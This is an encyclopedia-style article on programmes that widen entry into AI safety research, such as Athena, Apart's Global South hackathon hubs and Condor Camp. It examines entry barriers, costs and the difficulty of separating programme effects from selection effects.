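# Diversity and inclusion initiatives in AI safety and their effects

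## How people enter AI safety research, and why some programmes try to widen entry

AI safety research is technical and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The technical side includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour) and alignment (getting a system to do what people intend). *AI safety technical research career review*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes this work as a search for ways to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously and so lower the chance of a catastrophe. The policy side covers the laws, standards and agreements that govern how companies and states build AI.

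The field is small and draws on a narrow range of people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in other work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. MATS, a large research fellowship, reports in *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* that women made up 430 (31%) of the 1,373 applicants to its summer 2026 round who gave a gender. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and the neighbouring field of AI ethics, of whom 47.3% worked in North America and 44.1% in Europe. The MATS figure covers people applying to a fellowship rather than the field itself, and Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference. Their survey probably understates Asia's share, since China ranks second to the United States in ETO's *AI safety*, a tally of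 English-language papers that uses a very broad definition of the subject.

Since about 2022, several organisations have tried to bring a wider range of people into AI safety research. These efforts are part of field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting researchers.

### The usual route

Few universities offer a degree in AI safety, so newcomers tend to build a record through a series of short programmes. The first is usually an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people for work on AI safety and biosecurity, runs free online courses of 25 to 40 hours. Participants in its starting course, *AGI Strategy*, study for either five hours a day over five days or five hours a week over five weeks, in groups spread across time zones. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, its staff also look out for promising participants and introduce them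 to hiring managers and people who run fellowships.

Newcomers next do a short project, which gives them some work to show. Apart Research runs weekend hackathons in which teams have 48 hours to produce a small piece of research. By November 2025, more than 5,000 people had taken part in 45 of these hackathons and submitted 485 reports. Apart deliberately supports only the most promising entrants, first through a "studio" of four to six weeks and then through a fellowship of four to six months, because it wants many people to start and few to advance. People who need engineering skills first may take a bootcamp such as ARENA, which received about 370 applications for 30 places and taught 29 people in London in January and February 2026.

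The third step is a fellowship, in which a newcomer does research under a mentor, usually for two to six months, with pay or other support. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* separates part-time, unpaid, online fellowships from full-time ones. SPAR, which is part-time, accepted roughly 20% of applicants to several of its projects in autumn 2025, while MATS, which is full-time, accepted about 5% for summer 2026. Full-time fellowships offer far more support. For autumn 2026, MATS offered ten weeks with $5,000 a month for living expenses, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel.

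The next step is a job or a grant to work independently. BlueDot gives career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave their work to enter the field. Competition for jobs is stiff. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and with seven organisation leaders and recruiters. One organisation reported 670 applications for a single post.

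### What keeps people out

A free online course removes most financial and geographic barriers, but language barriers remain. A former editor in Russian-language media argues in *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety* that the disadvantage of working in a second language goes well beyond vocabulary, because readers can mistake unfamiliar phrasing for imprecise thinking. Cultural differences can be misread in a similar way. Much of the field grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. People in those circles state how confident they are in each claim and lay out their assumptions. Someone who learned to show authority through synthesis may seem to reason less well when only their style is different.

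At the project step, the main barrier is unpaid time. The same writer points out that anyone who can study, volunteer and build things for six months without an income is living on a subsidy, such as savings or a partner's salary. Weekend hackathons lower this barrier considerably, since people can try one without leaving a job or moving house. In-person bootcamps do not lower it. ARENA selected 34 people for its early 2026 round, and nine of them could not come, for a mixture of personal reasons. ARENA also advertises in narrow channels (a specialist job board, the field's own chat groups and a mailing list) because it wants applicants who already know something about AI safety. This is a sensible filter for a course that is not meant for beginners, but it also makes people without contacts less likely to hear of the course.

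Money is less of a barrier to a fellowship on the scale of MATS, which pays for travel and housing. MATS is open to all nationalities and says roughly half of its fellows are international. Location still matters, because ten weeks abroad means leaving a job or a family. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* begins with the case of skilled engineers and researchers in this position. Visas are also an obstacle for some. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* lists strict visa rules and lack of money among the things that could shut African developers out of safety research networks. Contacts matter too. When MATS (2026) analysed its own selection, references from AI safety organisations predicted admission better than any other kind of reference.

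Hiring combines several of these barriers. One senior professional in *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. Other employers ask for in-person work tests lasting several days, which are hard for candidates who need a visa or already have a job. Five of the people on the hiring side described questions about a candidate's values that in practice measured familiarity with the community: which events and programmes the candidate had attended, and whether they knew the vocabulary. A newcomer with twenty years in government can fail such a screen without anyone assessing their competence.

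Women may face further obstacles at every step. Athena, a mentorship programme for women and people of other marginalised genders, lists bias, family obligations, isolation and unwanted romantic approaches from male colleagues. In the comments on its announcement, a woman with five years in the field recalls a period when it felt like every senior researcher she approached for mentorship tried to date her and avoided her after she declined. She also found the community much less overtly hostile to women than neighbouring ones. Her account shows how a cultural problem can deprive women of contacts and so damage their careers.

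There is little evidence on how much each barrier matters. The former editor thinks contacts are the hardest barrier, since individuals can make up for a foreign degree by showing good work but cannot build a network alone. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel* surveyed 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who work in AI safety or hope to, and asked them to rate fifteen barriers. A lack of well-paid local jobs came first (3.11 out of 5) and a lack of mentorship second (3.03). A lack of strong local networks came eighth and financial limits ninth, although people aiming at policy work rated money much higher than technical people did (2.92 against 1.90). Mentors are a kind of contact, so the survey results are closer to the editor's view than the ranking suggests. But the editor's view rests on one person's experience, and the survey covered a mostly English-speaking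 region and left out everyone who had already given up.

Programmes that try to widen entry mostly go after one or two barriers each.

| Kind of initiative | What it provides | Barrier it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Mentorship for women and gender minorities, such as Athena | A mentor, a peer group, introductions | Contacts, culture |
| Regional hackathons, camps and fellowships, such as TARA | Training close to home, often part-time | Location, contacts |
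| Scholarships and stipends | Living costs, travel, time away from paid work | Money |
| Translation | Courses and core texts in other languages | Language |
| Changes to selection | Wider advertising, common scoring, blinding (hiding names or other personal details from whoever scores) | Contacts, culture |
| Codes of conduct | Rules of behaviour and a person to complain to | Culture |

TARA is designed around a specific barrier. It holds Saturday sessions in the Asia-Pacific region over 14 weeks so that participants can keep their jobs. But the former editor's warning applies to most of the table. The barriers interact, and someone who lacks money, contacts and fluent English may gain little from a programme that provides only one of them.

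### Three reasons for widening entry

The simplest argument for widening entry is the talent argument, which says that if barriers unrelated to ability keep able people out, lowering those barriers will bring more of them in. A commenter named Lewis told Athena's founder that "we need everyone we can get". Lewis, who values diversity, added that the point holds even for someone who does not. If the argument is right, a wider applicant pool should contain more people good enough to admit, and many of those admitted should be people who would not otherwise have entered the field. The pass rate, meaning the share of a group's applicants whom selectors judge good enough, could fall somewhat without refuting the argument, as long as the number of good applicants rises.

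The field already turns away most applicants, which is a problem for the talent argument. One hiring manager in *New talent is coming to AI safety* routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance immediately. If the shortage is of places and hiring capacity, more applicants will not produce more research. The talent argument must then assume that the wider pool includes people who are better than those now getting in, or who have skills the present pool lacks. That is plausible, given that some posts stay empty for months despite the applications, but a programme cannot show it just by filling its places.

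The ideas argument is that a wider group will notice problems and approaches that the present one misses. Athena's announcement makes this argument and relies on studies of diverse teams in other fields. If it is right, widening entry should change the questions researchers ask or the methods they use. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a content analysis of 2,182 published AI safety papers, found that none names Black or African-diaspora communities. This is some evidence of a gap in the topics covered, but it does not show that different authors would have chosen different topics.

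The woman with five years in the field offers a narrower version that seems easier to defend. She doubts that a researcher's background matters for fundamental work such as interpretability, but thinks it can help a great deal in applied work, for example in training a model when the people rating its answers want different things. If she is right, evidence of new ideas should appear in some research areas but not others, and an average across the whole field could hide it.

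One can accept the talent argument and reject this one. Another commenter on the Athena announcement expects gender diversity to have little effect on research ideas, though they admit to not having read the literature, and supports Athena anyway for the reason Lewis gave. The distinction matters in judging results, because a programme that brings in excellent researchers who then do the same kind of work as everyone else has succeeded only by the standard of the talent argument.

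The fairness argument has two forms. One is that people deserve a fair chance at a career in AI safety whatever their gender or country. The other is that people whom AI will affect deserve a say in how to make it safe. Athena appeals to the second when it argues that governments will draw their advisers from this field and that policy will reflect who those advisers are. In the discussion under *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a post about Africa, one participant remarks that African safety work exists but the wider field does not see it. Both forms are claims about what people are owed, so findings about research quality cannot settle them, but each has a testable part. The first implies that equally able people now have unequal chances. The second implies that newcomers should gain some influence over agendas, money or policy, so a programme that gave them a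 place but no influence would fail by that standard even if they published well.

### Telling a programme's effect from its choice of people

BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates get what it calls impactful roles within six months of a course. This figure doesn't measure the course's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened to participants and what would have happened to them without it. Some of the result could be a selection effect, meaning a difference in outcomes that comes from who was admitted rather than what the programme did.

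In a hypothetical example, a fellowship admits 20 of its 100 applicants. A year later, 12 of the 20 fellows (60%) work in AI safety, compared with 16 of the 80 rejected applicants (20%), a gap of 40 percentage points. But the selectors picked the strongest applicants. If 8 of the fellows (40%) would have found such work without the fellowship, its counterfactual effect is four people, or 20 percentage points, and the other 20 points of the gap are a selection effect.

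Surveys of former participants add a second selection effect, because alumni choose whether to reply. MATS received 123 replies to its 2025 alumni survey, and its analysts caution that those who replied were mostly engaged and successful, and that their views of what MATS did for them are subjective.

The placement rate of a programme meant to widen entry can overstate or understate its effect. A programme that picks women who already hold offers from other fellowships will have a high placement rate but may change very little. A programme in a city with no other route into the field may place fewer people, but nearly all of them would otherwise have done something else.

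## Mentorship and training programmes for women and gender minorities

Programmes for women in AI safety research range from an evening with a speaker to ten weeks of supervised research. Most try to provide contacts and a friendlier culture, but few do much to reduce financial barriers. Athena is one of the most intensive, and its founder has publicly answered questions about how well it worked.

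### How Athena works

Claire Short, a former MATS research fellow, announced the Athena programme in November 2023. Only women and people of other marginalised genders could apply, and they needed some experience of research or of technical work in industry. It encouraged people with non-traditional backgrounds to apply, and was open to people moving into the field and to those who had already started and wanted more support.

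Applicants had just under four weeks to answer questions online. The next step was an interview with Short and another AI safety researcher, and some applicants might also be interviewed by a possible mentor. Athena sought women who had technical ability but lacked a way into the field, which suits a short programme. The drawback is that women who pass such a selection are also the most likely to succeed without help.

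The first round opened in early 2024 with a week-long retreat in Oxford. In a later funding request on Manifund, a website where donors back charitable projects, Short listed 12 mentors, 13 fellows and 2 retreat-only fellows. New speakers came each day, and more than 25 people took part in all. Athena offered travel funding to anyone who needed it to attend.

For the next two months the fellows worked remotely, each with an established researcher as mentor. In the first request on Manifund, Short planned an hour of one-to-one meetings a week, but on the mentor sign-up form Athena asks mentors to talk with the fellow every week or two, help her sharpen her research question and methods, and introduce her to other researchers where useful. Fellows also had weekly research talks, and the plan included workshops on technical skills. At the end Athena offered help in finding jobs and grants, and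 a place in a research group, "paid or unpaid", for those who wanted one.

An hour a week for two months is only eight or nine hours with a mentor. If Athena changes a fellow's career, much of the effect probably comes from the week in Oxford, the other fellows and having to finish a project.

### The evidence from the first round

Short surveyed the fellows before, during and after the programme and described their feedback as positive overall. Some of them went on to MATS and other AI safety programmes. In 2024, when Short was raising money for a second round, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked on Manifund for evidence that the first had worked. Nanda asked in particular about its counterfactual effect, since fellows who went on to MATS might have got in anyway.

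Short replied that the surveys had not asked about this directly, and doubted that a direct question was the best way to find out. The closest question asked whether enrolling in Athena would offer "distinctive advantages or methods", unavailable elsewhere, for entering the field. Ten of the twelve who answered said yes. One said Athena was good but so were other fellowships, and one said "to some extent".

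These answers are encouraging but do not settle Nanda's question. Respondents were asked what the programme *will* offer, so their answers record expectations. A fellow could believe that Athena offered something unique and still have an offer from MATS. The respondents had also chosen to apply to a women's programme, so they were likely to see some special value in it.

Short's doubt about a direct question is reasonable, because people find it hard to say what they would have done without the programme. Short could have learned more by asking which other programmes each fellow had applied to that winter and whether any had accepted her, and by finding out what happened to the women who reached an interview but did not get a place. With 13 fellows, this information could not have produced the kind of precise estimate that randomised trials of mentoring in other fields aim for, but donors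 could have learned from it whether Athena was mostly choosing women who already had another route into AI safety.

Adría Alonso, one of the mentors, says on Athena's recruitment page, *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women*, that the programme gets some competent researchers into the field "that otherwise may not have" entered it. Alonso had worked with the fellows and could judge their ability. But the quotation appears in an advertisement, and Alonso does not say how many such researchers there were.

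Short told Nanda that a retrospective was under way and offered to share it with possible funders. It does not seem to be public. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 13 fellows still work in AI safety research, or how many had not planned to before they joined Athena.

Athena recruited again in 2025. *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)*, a listing on the effective altruism website, gives a deadline of 25 August 2025 for a ten-week remote programme with a one-week retreat. The recruitment page describes what looks like the same round, from 14 October to 22 December, with the retreat in November. A retreat partway through gives fellows something to discuss when they meet, but they have to start work before they know one another. Neither notice gives the number of fellows Athena planned to take. It is unclear how the round went or whether another followed in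 2026.

The recruitment page lists a minimum commitment of 20 hours a week, or about 200 hours over the ten weeks. Short's budget for a second round included travel, the retreat, operations staff, computing and other research costs, but no living stipend. A woman with a full-time job and small children would struggle to find those unpaid hours, a problem the programme addresses much less well than problems with contacts and culture.

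### Pairs, hackathons and career advice

A few months before Athena was announced, Epoch AI (2023) and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a lighter mentorship programme on AI forecasting. Epoch AI studies trends in AI, and FRI studies how to make better predictions. The programme was open to women, non-binary people and transgender people of all genders who were over 21, whatever their experience. A project might estimate how much computing power the large AI companies have, or track how much text language models can take in at once.

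Participants worked in pairs under one of six mentors, three from each institute. They committed at least ten hours a week from 3 July to 1 September, including one meeting with their mentor and another with the whole group. Working in pairs saves mentors' time and gives each newcomer a colleague working on the same problem. Epoch AI also offered $1,000 to any participant who asked. At the minimum hours, that is about $11 an hour, which would not replace a salary but might pay for some childcare.

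*Do you want to skill up in forecasting AI development?* (De la Lama, 2023) advertised the programme to a mailing list for women in machine learning, many of whom may never have come across AI safety. The message went out on 16 June, but applications closed on 23 June, even after the organisers had extended the deadline by four days. The programme was open to people worldwide, but meetings were planned for between 4pm and 7pm British time, which is after midnight in Tokyo and Sydney.

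Epoch AI's announcement includes no results, such as the number of applicants or pairs, or a list of what they wrote. A commenter on the copy posted to the Effective Altruism Forum (Epoch, 2023) called the programme's eligibility rule, "everyone but cis men", a "pretty vile policy". Organisers who restrict eligibility should expect some people to see the restriction as unfair, regardless of whether it is legal.

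The Women in AI Safety Hackathon was aimed at women but avoided that objection by letting anyone enter. Apart Research, BlueDot Impact and the network Women Who Do Data organised it for the weekend of International Women's Day in March 2025. *Hackathon Women in AI Safety Research*, the invitation from 42AI, a student group that hosted the Paris site, says that the event was open to women and men and that entrants needed no experience of AI safety.

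Teams in the Women in AI Safety Hackathon chose between tracks in interpretability, social science and public education. The event offered $600 in prizes for each track, as well as computing credits, and people could take part in person or online, according to Women in Tech Dubai's *Women in AI Safety Hackathon*. More than 350 people took part worldwide, according to 42AI's *Hackathon Women in AI Safety*. At the Paris site, 15 people in five teams submitted work on subjects such as bias in CV screening and safeguards for medical chatbots. For most of them, it was a first attempt at a research paper.

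The women's hackathon drew 350 people, roughly three times the average of about 110 for Apart Research's hackathons. Its focus on women, and partners who already reach them, may well have brought in people who would have ignored an ordinary hackathon. The published total does not show how many participants were women, how many had entered a hackathon before, or how many went on to Apart's studio or fellowship. The number who went on would be a better sign of lasting effect than attendance.

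Magnify Mentoring offers career advice to people who want careers that do good, in AI safety or elsewhere. Pairs meet for 60 to 90 minutes a month for six months (Magnify Mentoring, 2025). The total of six to nine hours is close to the mentor time in Athena's plan, but the programme requires much less of each participant overall because it has no retreat or research project. By July 2025 it was accepting people of all genders from underrepresented groups, with a focus on low- and middle-income countries, low-income households and ethnic minorities.

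Magnify has published more about its results than Athena, Epoch AI or the hackathon's organisers. It had 203 mentees in 2024–25, and *Magnify Mentoring* (KMF, 2025) reports 24 changes of plan and 10 "accelerations" among those who answered a survey. If no one appears in both counts, that is 34 people, or 17% of the 203 mentees. The share among respondents must be higher, but KMF does not say how many people replied. Mentees across all rounds gave an average of 8.87 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend the programme. The figures do not separate women from men or AI safety from other careers, so they provide little evidence on whether such advice brings women into AI safety.

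Successif advises mid-career and senior professionals and now concentrates on risks from AI. It is open to everyone but also runs workshops for women. One of these, BlueDot Impact's *Workshop*, was a 90-minute London session on entering technical safety or policy work, followed by a social, and was open only to women and marginalised genders. In 2023, Successif published lessons drawn from 102 former advisees, of whom 43 (42%) were women, well above women's 31% share of MATS applicants. The comparison is loose because Successif's clients then had interests ranging from climate change to animal welfare, but a service open to everyone can evidently reach many women.

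By July 2025, Successif had held more than 400 sessions with over 200 professionals. Its *Insights for people transitioning into AI Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation* describes a school principal who was offered a research manager job at an AI governance think tank and a digital designer who became a project director at an alignment organisation. These cases show that people who are not engineers can enter the field. However, Successif chose which successes to describe, and it gives no placement rate or breakdown by gender alongside them.

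### What a women-only setting is supposed to change

Mixed programmes also provide mentors and advice. Organisers who restrict eligibility to women and gender minorities expect that setting to bring additional benefits, mainly greater confidence and more contacts and role models.

Successif gives the fullest account of how confidence affects women's job searches. Its advisers found that well-qualified women often apply for jobs below their level, which they call "underreach", and play down their achievements in interviews. When a woman fears she is unqualified for a job, the advisers point out that the employer will reject her if that is true, and they help her apply anyway. Successif started women-only workshops to address these habits, and its preliminary evaluation suggested that participants became better at describing their achievements to employers. One of Athena's 2024 fellows said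 she felt "so much more confident" about applying for jobs.

A reader of Successif's post commented that people at their work often came out of management training feeling much improved, but it was hard to tell whether they had become better managers. If underreach is the problem, an effective workshop should lead women to apply for more jobs, and more senior ones, than they otherwise would have. Applications are easy to count, but Athena and Successif have instead reported how women felt or how they presented themselves.

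There is a stronger case that Athena helps its fellows through contacts. References from within the field carry weight in selection for MATS, and an Athena fellow leaves knowing an established researcher who has followed her work for two months. That researcher's reference could get her into a fellowship that would have rejected her the year before, even if her ability had not changed. Some of the fellows who went on to MATS may well owe their places to Athena, which leaves Nanda's question of how many.

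A mixed mentorship could supply the same reference, so contacts alone do not justify restricting eligibility. The better argument comes from the researcher who remembered senior men trying to date her when she asked them for mentorship. Athena gives a woman a mentor who has agreed to a defined role, so she does not have to approach strangers one at a time, and she can go to the organiser if something goes wrong. Athena's announcement restricts who may be a fellow but not who may be a mentor, so the protection comes from this arrangement more than from an absence of men.

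Role models can also counter the impression that the field is for men. Another 2024 fellow said on Athena's recruitment page that seeing so many men had made her start to think of the field as a "male thing", and that it was good to see other women interested in it. Much cheaper events can have this effect too. *Women in AI Safety London Meetup* (2024) announced the first in a series of London evenings, an August 2024 talk by Rebecca Gorman, who runs the company Aligned AI. The third, at the offices of LISA, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers, drew 37 people. In San Francisco, 157 went to a *Women in AI Ethics and Safety Happy Hour*. An evening reaches far more women than a fellowship, but it doesn't provide them with a finished project or a referee.

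A commenter on Athena's announcement, who thought little of the studies it cites, said that a simpler claim would have been fair enough: some women like women-only programmes, so offering one helps with recruitment. This claim could hold even if women don't learn better apart from men, as long as some able women would apply to Athena and not to a mixed fellowship. Short reported that many people had asked for a second round because they wanted to apply. A question on the application form could have established whether those women were also applying to mixed programmes.

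### Small cohorts, uncertain money and the next step

Athena's small size limits what it can do and what anyone can learn from it. With 13 fellows, one person leaving the field changes the placement rate by nearly eight percentage points. A small programme also depends heavily on its organiser. Short planned and ran every part of the first round, so the programme had little to fall back on if Short became ill or took another job.

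Athena's funding has been uncertain from the start. Before the first round, Lightspeed Grants, a fast-moving funding scheme, gave Athena part of what it had asked for. Short asked Manifund for more money to bring additional women to the retreat and to pay people who had already worked on the project for months. Manifund's transaction record for Short shows $20,000 for that round, or about $1,500 per fellow on top of the Lightspeed money, and $8,000 for the second round.

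Short had hoped to begin that second round in January or February 2025. In autumn 2024 it still had no grant, and Manifund reopened the appeal until 15 October at the request of Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS. The later round that Athena advertised was for autumn 2025, more than a year and a half after the Oxford retreat. Gaps like this harm a programme that depends on contacts, because mentors make other commitments and a woman who was ready to change career in early 2024 may have given up by the time applications reopen.

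EA Funds announced in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* that the fund, for years a source of grants for individuals and small projects in AI safety, no longer takes applications. EA Funds has launched a Transformative AI Fund in its place, so as much money may be available as before, but small organisers now have to learn what a new fund supports. Larger services have had less trouble getting funding. Open Philanthropy's *Successif Career Advising* (2024) records a grant of $1,149,000 over two years, about 41 times what Athena received through Manifund for both rounds. Successif serves far more people, and its grant was for advising professionals in general. Still, two years of secure funding allow an organisation to hire staff and follow up its alumni, which Athena most needed to do.

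Even a well-funded mentorship needs to lead to further opportunities. Athena can introduce fellows to research groups but has no paid posts to offer them, and those who take unpaid places need savings or a second job for longer. The hackathon offered a clearer next step, because Apart could invite promising teams into its studio. For most women, though, the next step is an open competition for a place on a fellowship such as MATS.

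That competition also affects how to count a success. If a former Athena fellow wins a MATS place that would otherwise have gone to someone else, the field gains no additional researcher. On the talent argument, the gain is only how much better a researcher she is than the person she displaced. That difference could be large if selectors had been overlooking women like her, and close to zero if they had not. On the fairness argument, her place counts as a success if she was as good as the other applicants and had previously lacked a fair chance.

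## Regional hackathons, camps and fellowships

Athena asked its fellows to travel to Oxford for a week, but regional programmes mostly try to offer training within Latin America, Africa and Asia, for people who cannot easily travel to London or San Francisco. Many organisers say they target the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of those regions and the Pacific. The formats are weekend hackathons, camps of about a week, and fellowships of two months or more. Longer formats cost far more per person, with a place costing $35 at one hackathon and about $20,500 at one fellowship.

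### A weekend: Apart's Global South hackathon

In June 2026 Apart Research ran a hackathon for the Global South with 17 physical hubs, including ones in Guadalajara and Hanoi. Teams submitted 216 reports of four to eight pages on technical safety, AI security, responsible AI or governance. Local organisers found the venues, speakers and participants, while Apart supplied the prizes, the judging and the online platform.

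*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes how Gelves, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, set up the hub in six weeks. Gelves asked every applicant which problem they wanted to work on and how they would start, and gave priority to people who had already engaged with AI safety. There were 179 applicants for about 40 places. Gelves accepted about 60, expecting some to drop out, and 33 turned up at a rented house on the Friday. On the last day, which was also the day of a national election, 24 people were still working. Of the 33 participants, 25 submitted work, in 11 reports.

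AI Safety México ran two hackathon hubs at once, in Mérida and Guadalajara, and drew most of its participants from two partner universities. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 106 people registered and 65 attended, 3 of them online. Most were students or early in their careers, and none had published or done research on AI safety. The organisers prepared them with talks in the preceding months and a three-hour practice hackathon on the first day. Because mentors noticed during the practice that many participants expected to build a product, they had time to steer them towards a research question. The event ran mainly in Spanish, which the organisers think removed a real barrier.

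| | Bogotá | Mérida and Guadalajara |
|---|---|---|
| Applied or registered | 179 | 106 |
| Attended | 33 | 65 |
| Reports submitted | 11 | 19 |
| Cash cost | $3,430 | about $2,275 |
| Cost per attendee | $104 | $35 |
| Cost per report | $312 | about $120 |
| Reports in the top 20% overall | 6 | 1 |

The Mexican hubs were cheaper mainly because universities and a state innovation centre lent them space. In Bogotá the house cost $528, including beds for people from other cities, and food cost $1,594, nearly half the budget. Some of the food was wasted because Gelves had paid in advance for 40 people through Sunday. The Mexican cost per report is a little uncertain because Apart's catalogue lists only 14 projects from the two cities. The other five teams presumably gave another location.

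Both budgets leave out the organisers' time. Gelves worked nights and weekends around a full-time job, and the Mexican team of six volunteers spent about three months preparing. If Gelves had been paid $15 an hour for 20 hours a week over six weeks, the total cost would have risen by $1,800, and the cost per attendee from $104 to about $158. Apart's central costs would be additional. The published figures therefore show the cost of adding a hub run by unpaid organisers.

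Participants also used their own mobile data and paid for their own computing time, because the internet connection at the Bogotá house was unreliable and Gelves had not secured any computing credits. These costs were awkward for an event meant to widen access.

### Prizes and placings

Teams at the Bogotá hub won two of the hackathon's six main prizes and two of its seven honourable mentions. The prizes are weaker evidence than they look because Apart allotted three to Latin America, two to Asia-Pacific and one to Africa, so a Latin American winner had to beat only other Latin American entries. Latin American teams also had better odds. Gelves's figures for each hub city work out to one main prize for every 15 reports from Latin American hubs, every 26 from Asian hubs and every 32 from African hubs.

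The overall placings avoid this problem because they rank all 216 reports together. Six of Bogotá's 11 reports reached the top 20%, compared with about two for an average hub of that size. Four were in the top 10% and three in the top 5%. If every report had an equal chance, a particular hub with 11 reports would get six or more into the top 20% only about once in 86 tries. Luck always plays some part in which of 17 hubs does best, but it probably doesn't fully explain Bogotá's result. Da Nang's only report also reached the top 5% but received neither a prize nor a mention.

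Mexico did less well. Of its 19 reports, one reached the top 20% and four reached the top half, compared with about four and nine or ten for an average set of that size. Montalvo and colleagues reasonably call the result notable for a group with almost no experience. Their conclusion that experience mattered less than they expected is harder to accept, because Bogotá, which favoured people with some background, did much better. Bogotá also spent less per strong report, at about $570 for each one in the top 20%, against about $2,275 in Mexico.

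Gelves mainly credits Bogotá's strong applicant pool to its judges and speakers, who included people from OpenAI, Google and the United Nations and were nearly all Colombian or based in Colombia. They gave applicants a reason to take a first-time organiser seriously. Gelves also recommends asking applicants what they want to build, and says this predicts the quality of a report better than credentials do. That may be right, but Gelves does not compare applicants' answers with their scores. Mentors were available throughout both the Bogotá and Mexico events, so their presence cannot explain the gap between the two. The simplest explanation is a selection effect, since Bogotá could turn away two applicants in three.

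It is less clear that a physical hub improves the work. Teams in the 17 hub cities submitted 129 of the 216 reports. Teams that gave other locations submitted the remaining 87, but took four of the six main prizes and slightly more than half the places in the top 10%. Hub-city teams did better in the next 10%, so 23% of their reports reached the top 20% overall, compared with roughly 15% of the others. Without Bogotá, the hub cities' share falls to 20%, which is what chance would produce. A hub may still matter for people who would never have entered alone or who would have given up on the Saturday, but published placings don't show whether it does.

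Of the 16 Bogotá attendees who answered Apart's survey afterwards, 14 said they were trying to move into AI safety and 9 said they were continuing their project or starting a related one. Gelves rightly advises caution about the first figure, because half of the attendees did not answer and those who did had just finished an intense weekend. Apart took one Mexican project, on regulation for a middle-sized power, into its fellowship, which is a firmer sign of progress. When Gelves wrote, a month after the event, Apart had not yet announced whether any of the Bogotá teams would go further.

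### A week: Condor Camp

Condor Camp, which started in Brazil, brought talented university students together for about a week to learn about AI safety and work out how to enter the field. Later camps included lectures on alignment and governance, practical exercises with the speakers, short talks by participants and career workshops. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) records a grant of $301,197 for the Brazilian camps, and Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists a second grant of $652,465 the following year. The two grants total about $954,000, though the organisation behind the camps also ran other short courses.

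Condor Camp surveyed two of its Brazilian cohorts, after six and twelve months respectively, and 70% of participants replied. It reports that 32% of alumni had shifted towards careers in AI safety, 23% had done some research and 25% were working on community building. Only 4% held AI safety positions by its own definition, which includes places on SPAR, a part-time online fellowship. Undergraduates can't fairly be expected to have jobs in the field within a year, but about six times as many alumni were working on community building as held a position. If the camp mostly produces organisers of further programmes, its contribution to research depends on those programmes eventually producing researchers.

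Condor asked its latest Brazilian cohort how likely they were to have achieved similar outcomes without the camp, a question Athena's surveys had left out, and 82% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". These answers are guesses, but they are more believable in Brazil than they would be in London because Brazil had so few alternatives. Condor also tried to choose students who were new to the field, so that it would not take credit for people already on their way into it. Bogotá instead chose people who already knew the field, and got strong reports. An organiser who wants both newcomers and strong reports has to find people who can do good research but have not yet considered AI safety.

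The student group impactRIO, in Rio de Janeiro, ran courses, and its members also applied to camps. *1-year update on impactRIO* says the club began in July 2023 with support from Condor and others. *1-year update on impactRIO, the first AI safety group in Brazil* says that 26 people had completed at least one of its courses. Eleven organisers and members applied to Condor Camp and five got in, as did six other students who had heard about it from the group. Eight applied to ML4Good, a machine-learning bootcamp, and three got in. One person attended Athena. FGV, a Brazilian university, reports that two earlier participants returned to a later camp as a mentor and a facilitator.

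This movement between programmes is healthy, but it makes their totals hard to add up. A student who takes the Rio course, attends Condor Camp and then joins a fellowship can be counted as a success three times. The Rio group also faced a shortage of researchers and advisers that no camp could fix. Its director knew of only about five Brazilians working full-time on AI safety research, and students who wanted to try it could not find an adviser at their university. The university also objected to the group's existence and temporarily withdrew its support.

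In November 2024 Condor took the model to South Africa, with 24 participants. It planned seven full days of sessions, and a local group, AI Safety Cape Town, was to support the students afterwards. Condor asked participants before and after the camp what was keeping them out of the field.

| Barrier | People naming it before | People naming it after |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 15 | 8 |
| Lack of contacts | 11 | 9 |
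| Unclear career path | 11 | 8 |
| Funding | 5 | 10 |

The camp seems to have helped most with knowledge, as one would expect from a week of teaching. Worries about funding doubled, but this need not mean the camp did harm. People who have only just heard of a career rarely wonder who will pay them while they enter it, and a week spent looking at fellowships and unpaid projects would make them worry about money much more.

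Condor calculates its percentages from a total of 25 people, although it gives the number of participants as 24. Fewer may have answered after the camp, since on another question Condor equates seven people with 38.89%, which implies 18 replies. If only 18 people answered the second survey on barriers, the nine who worried about contacts would be 50% of respondents, up from 44% before the camp, and the apparent improvement would be a slight worsening. Funding worries would have risen from 20% to 56%, instead of the 40% that Condor reports. Knowledge would still have improved, but by much less.

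Condor also tracked what participants did next. Eight applied to entry-level programmes such as fellowships at Impact Academy and Anthropic. All eight passed the first screening and two reached later stages, though Condor does not say whether either got a place. Six participants, who may include some of these applicants, founded the first AI safety groups at the universities of Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Two worked on evaluations for the British government's AI Security Institute through the Cape Town group. Eight serious applications is a respectable result for 24 students who were mostly new to the subject, but most of the eight were then turned down in open competition, a difficulty Athena's alumni also faced.

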